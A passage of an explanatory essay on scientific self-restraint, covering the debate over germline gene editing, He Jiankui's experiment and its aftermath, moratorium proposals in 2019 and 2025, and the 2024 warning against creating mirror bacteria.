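The committee said that neither condition had yet been met, but didn't say how anyone would recognise a consensus. A society of millions can't talk until no serious objection remains, as a group of twelve can, so someone would have to choose a substitute, such as a poll, a parliamentary vote or a citizens' panel. These could give different answers.

It was also unclear which society had to agree. The committee described the human genome as shared among all nations, yet accepted that each nation regulates its own clinics. If most people in one country approved of editing out a fatal disease and most people in a neighboring country did not, a clinic could say the condition was met and its critics could deny it. The committee asked the academies to create an international forum, but only to discuss and advise, and nobody had the job of declaring that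 a consensus existed.

Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) object in *Germline genome editing* that the phrase suggests all of society can take part, although poverty and other disadvantages exclude much of the world. In *Human genome editing*, Townsend (2020) doubts that people will ever reach a true consensus on whether to edit embryos, but still thinks governments should consult them. The 2025 superintelligence statement includes a similar condition, which has the same weakness.

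In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". Françoise Baylis, a philosopher who had signed the 2015 statement, objected in *Human Germline Genome Editing* (2017), asking how the American academies had moved the practice from "irresponsible" to "permissible" in 14 months. According to *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*, later international reports made a similar shift, focusing less on whether society wanted germline editing at all and more on the rules under which it might be acceptable.

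### He Jiankui's experiment

In January 2017, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving CRISPR's safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he asked a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval to do it, as the journalist Jon Cohen (2019) reported in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*.

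His application relied on the February report. He told the reviewers that the US academies had just approved embryo editing for serious disease "for the first time", according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* The academies are not a regulator and had not approved any experiment. They had warned in the report that the technique was not ready for people, but had also declined to call for a moratorium. In November 2018 he told a second summit, in Hong Kong, that he had followed their guidelines, as Begley (2019) recounts in *For Rules on Creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from Edited Embryos*.

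This was a poor reading of the report. He Jiankui recruited couples in which the husband had HIV, and tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The clinic could already keep the father's virus from the embryo by washing his sperm, so the edit treated no disease. Clearer wording in the report would have left him with one less argument to give the hospital, but it might not have stopped him, since he had ignored his own warning within weeks of giving it.

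Gene-edited twin girls were born in October 2018. He Jiankui planned to announce their birth after the Hong Kong summit, but a reporter found his entry in a Chinese registry of clinical trials and published the story the day before the summit began.

#### Who knew

Ryan Ferrell, a publicist who worked for He Jiankui, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what He was doing. Several had tried to discourage him. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, warned him that he was risking the child's health and asked not to be "kept in the loop". Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, said he had advised against the experiment and then urged He to get proper approval. Quake replied "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" when he learned of the pregnancy.

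Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice University, was in the room when the first couples discussed their consent. His lawyers denied that he had met the parents. Greely (2019) names Deem, Mello and Quake among at least seven academics who had hints or direct knowledge and said nothing.

A voluntary limit depends on colleagues to notice and report a breach. The colleagues who knew about He Jiankui's work stayed silent. He had told them in confidence, and they had no obvious office to inform. Some may also have believed that he would listen to them. In March 2019 an editorial in *Nature* proposed a way for scientists to report dangerous research, along with a public registry of approved embryo-editing studies.

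#### What it cost him

He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company. On December 30, 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two embryologists who had worked with him received lighter sentences.

All three pleaded guilty to practising medicine illegally. The summit's organisers could condemn the experiment, but only a government could punish it, and the Chinese government had to use a law written for unlicensed doctors. Townsend points out that the three had broken Chinese regulations and ethical rules, but no civil or criminal law specifically prohibited what they did. She suggests that a team with medical licences might have escaped conviction. China has since tightened its laws.

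### The argument over a moratorium, 2019

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment but rejected calls for a moratorium, according to Michigan Public (2018). Four months later, 18 scientists and bioethicists from seven countries called for one in *Nature*. They wanted governments to pledge not to allow germline editing for a fixed period, and suggested five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, joined an open international assessment and had broad support among its own people (Jon Cohen, *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, 2019).

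These terms partly fixed the 2015 statement. They gave the pause a likely length and made clear that each country needed only its own public's support, but they still didn't specify how to measure that support.

The signers included Paul Berg, who had led the call for the recombinant DNA pause in 1974, and Eric Lander, who ran the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts. Both had signed the 2015 statement. Berg now thought that "clucking" about irresponsible experiments had failed and that scientists should have asked for a moratorium, according to Science News Explores' *Some scientists ask for ban on the gene editing of babies*.

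Three other members of the 2015 committee disagreed with them:

- David Baltimore, its chair, agreed that germline editing was not yet safe or justified, but saw no need for a moratorium and had called such a ban "draconian".
- George Daley, dean of Harvard Medical School, asked how long a moratorium should last and who would decide to lift it, as WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies* reports.
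- Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR, feared driving researchers into hiding. She preferred strict regulation to a moratorium of indefinite length, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*.

Others thought a moratorium would add little. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, noted that many countries already prohibited germline editing, and worried that researchers would lose funding. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University thought investigating and punishing He Jiankui would be a better deterrent. The bioethicist Alta Charo thought the two camps differed only in the words they used.

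Charo was right that both sides opposed any use for now, but the choice of word has practical effects. Under a moratorium, scientists must wait for a government's approval, whereas a list of standards lets them decide for themselves that they have met it, as He Jiankui did. Binding regulation also avoids this problem, so Doudna's alternative was stronger than the moratorium wherever a government would adopt it.

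Lander admitted that nobody could force a country to keep its pledge, and proposed to enforce it through "international opprobrium". The threat of condemnation is a weak deterrent for someone who expects praise. He Jiankui went ahead with his experiment even though at least one adviser had warned him that it could ruin his reputation.

Kaan and her co-authors also point out that researchers can move to countries with looser rules. He Jiankui had considered this, and in August 2017 he asked a consultant to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism" in China or perhaps Thailand. Kaan's group propose putting pressure on the organisations that support such work, including fertility clinics, suppliers, funders and journals. Clinics and suppliers are the more useful targets, since a company selling edited embryos does not need to publish in a journal.

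The academies chose to work on standards. Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, wanted a new commission to decide what evidence would justify "a green light", according to Scientific American. Governments never made the joint five-year pledge.

### The ten-year call, 2025

On May 27, 2025, three organisations asked for a ten-year global moratorium on germline editing: the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies among others. They argued that there was too little evidence that the editing was safe, that few patients needed it while other treatments were improving quickly, and that there was no global ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025).

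The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. Most members also gave up little by supporting it. They develop treatments for existing patients, and another scandal over edited babies could hurt that business. This commercial interest doesn't make their reasons wrong, but the people whose restraint mattered most were outside the three organisations.

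Some of those people were starting companies. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would work on editing embryos. That November the three organisations repeated their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), which criticised "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice and claims that the technology was ready.

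The moratorium's end date is already less firm than it looked. Ten years from the original call would be May 2035. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argued against any use for "at least the next 10 years", which runs to 2036, and wanted the moratorium to last until there were robust ethical and legal rules. A company planning its research can't tell whether the moratorium will end on a set date or once those rules exist.

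### The warning about mirror bacteria, 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution can't produce one, because it would have to flip all these molecules at once, but scientists might be able to build one in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

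In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply inside people, animals and plants almost unopposed. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. It could still find food, because some bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

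Most of the scientists who signed the warning about mirror bacteria had been sceptical of the risk at first. Some had hoped to create the bacteria themselves, and two signers write in Think Global Health that some had spent years working towards it. Their change of mind is stronger evidence of danger than a warning from people with nothing to give up, although scientists who study a risk together can make the same mistakes.

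#### The proposed red line

Adamala and her colleagues proposed banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and having funders publicly refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins from which to assemble a cell, because researchers can disguise their goals. They suggested monitoring orders for the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA.

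The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria rejected biological containment, which had helped biologists reach agreement at Asilomar, because someone could fairly easily remove the safeguards from a weakened mirror bacterium. They thought research on individual mirror molecules could continue, since these may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

The ban would hold unless "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger. Nobody has the job of judging that evidence, but this condition is easier to work with than societal consensus. Scientists can gather some of the evidence safely, for example by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules.

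#### Objections

British government advisers have pointed out that mirror bacteria might also be less able to infect normal cells, according to the Russian-language news site kz24.news. The 38 scientists acknowledge that the bacteria would be worse at using many nutrients. The danger is therefore uncertain, but they see little benefit in mirror bacteria that chemists could not get in other ways, so even a low probability of harm justifies stopping.

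Deciding which neighbouring research to restrict is harder. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to restrict it without hindering legitimate science, particularly work on synthetic cells. Biologists are trying to build an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts. If they succeed, anyone with a supply of mirror parts could use the same method to build a mirror bacterium. Adamala and her colleagues want most of that research to continue. Their red line could therefore hold for years while a mirror bacterium becomes easier to build.

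#### What followed

Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 that mirror cells might spread with catastrophic results. That year *The Economist* urged countries to agree not to fund mirror organisms, which suggests they had not yet agreed.

In July 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises it. RAND's researchers warn that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. Some scientists might continue because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk, and others might want a weapon. The strategy begins with talks between the United States and other scientific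 powers, especially China, because an agreement among allies alone could start the competition it was meant to prevent.

### Agreeing before a technique works

The scientists who gave up on mirror bacteria lost a research goal and perhaps some grants, but they had no product to withdraw and no patients waiting for treatment. By the 2015 summit on human gene editing, biologists already had a cheap editing tool, Chinese researchers had used it on embryos that could not have led to a live birth, and fertility clinics had the skills to start a pregnancy. Ten years later, investors also stood to lose money if the work stopped.

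An early agreement also has to bind fewer people, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. If each laboratory able to do the work has an independent 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 4.9% with five laboratories and 87% with 200. Joliot's laboratory alone defeated the secrecy plan in 1939, and He Jiankui needed only a small team and a willing clinic. Few groups could attempt to build a mirror bacterium soon, because it would take large investments and several major advances. Restricting mirror genomes and monitoring chemical orders would help keep the number of capable groups low.

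Punishment after the fact is less useful against mirror bacteria than against gene-edited babies. A court jailed He Jiankui after the twins were born, and the sentence may have deterred others. If a mirror bacterium escaped and spread, convicting its maker would not contain it, so someone would have to discover the project before it succeeded. A team large enough to make one would be hard to hide from colleagues and suppliers. But about 60 people had some idea of what He Jiankui was doing, yet the public learned of it from a reporter who read a trial registry.
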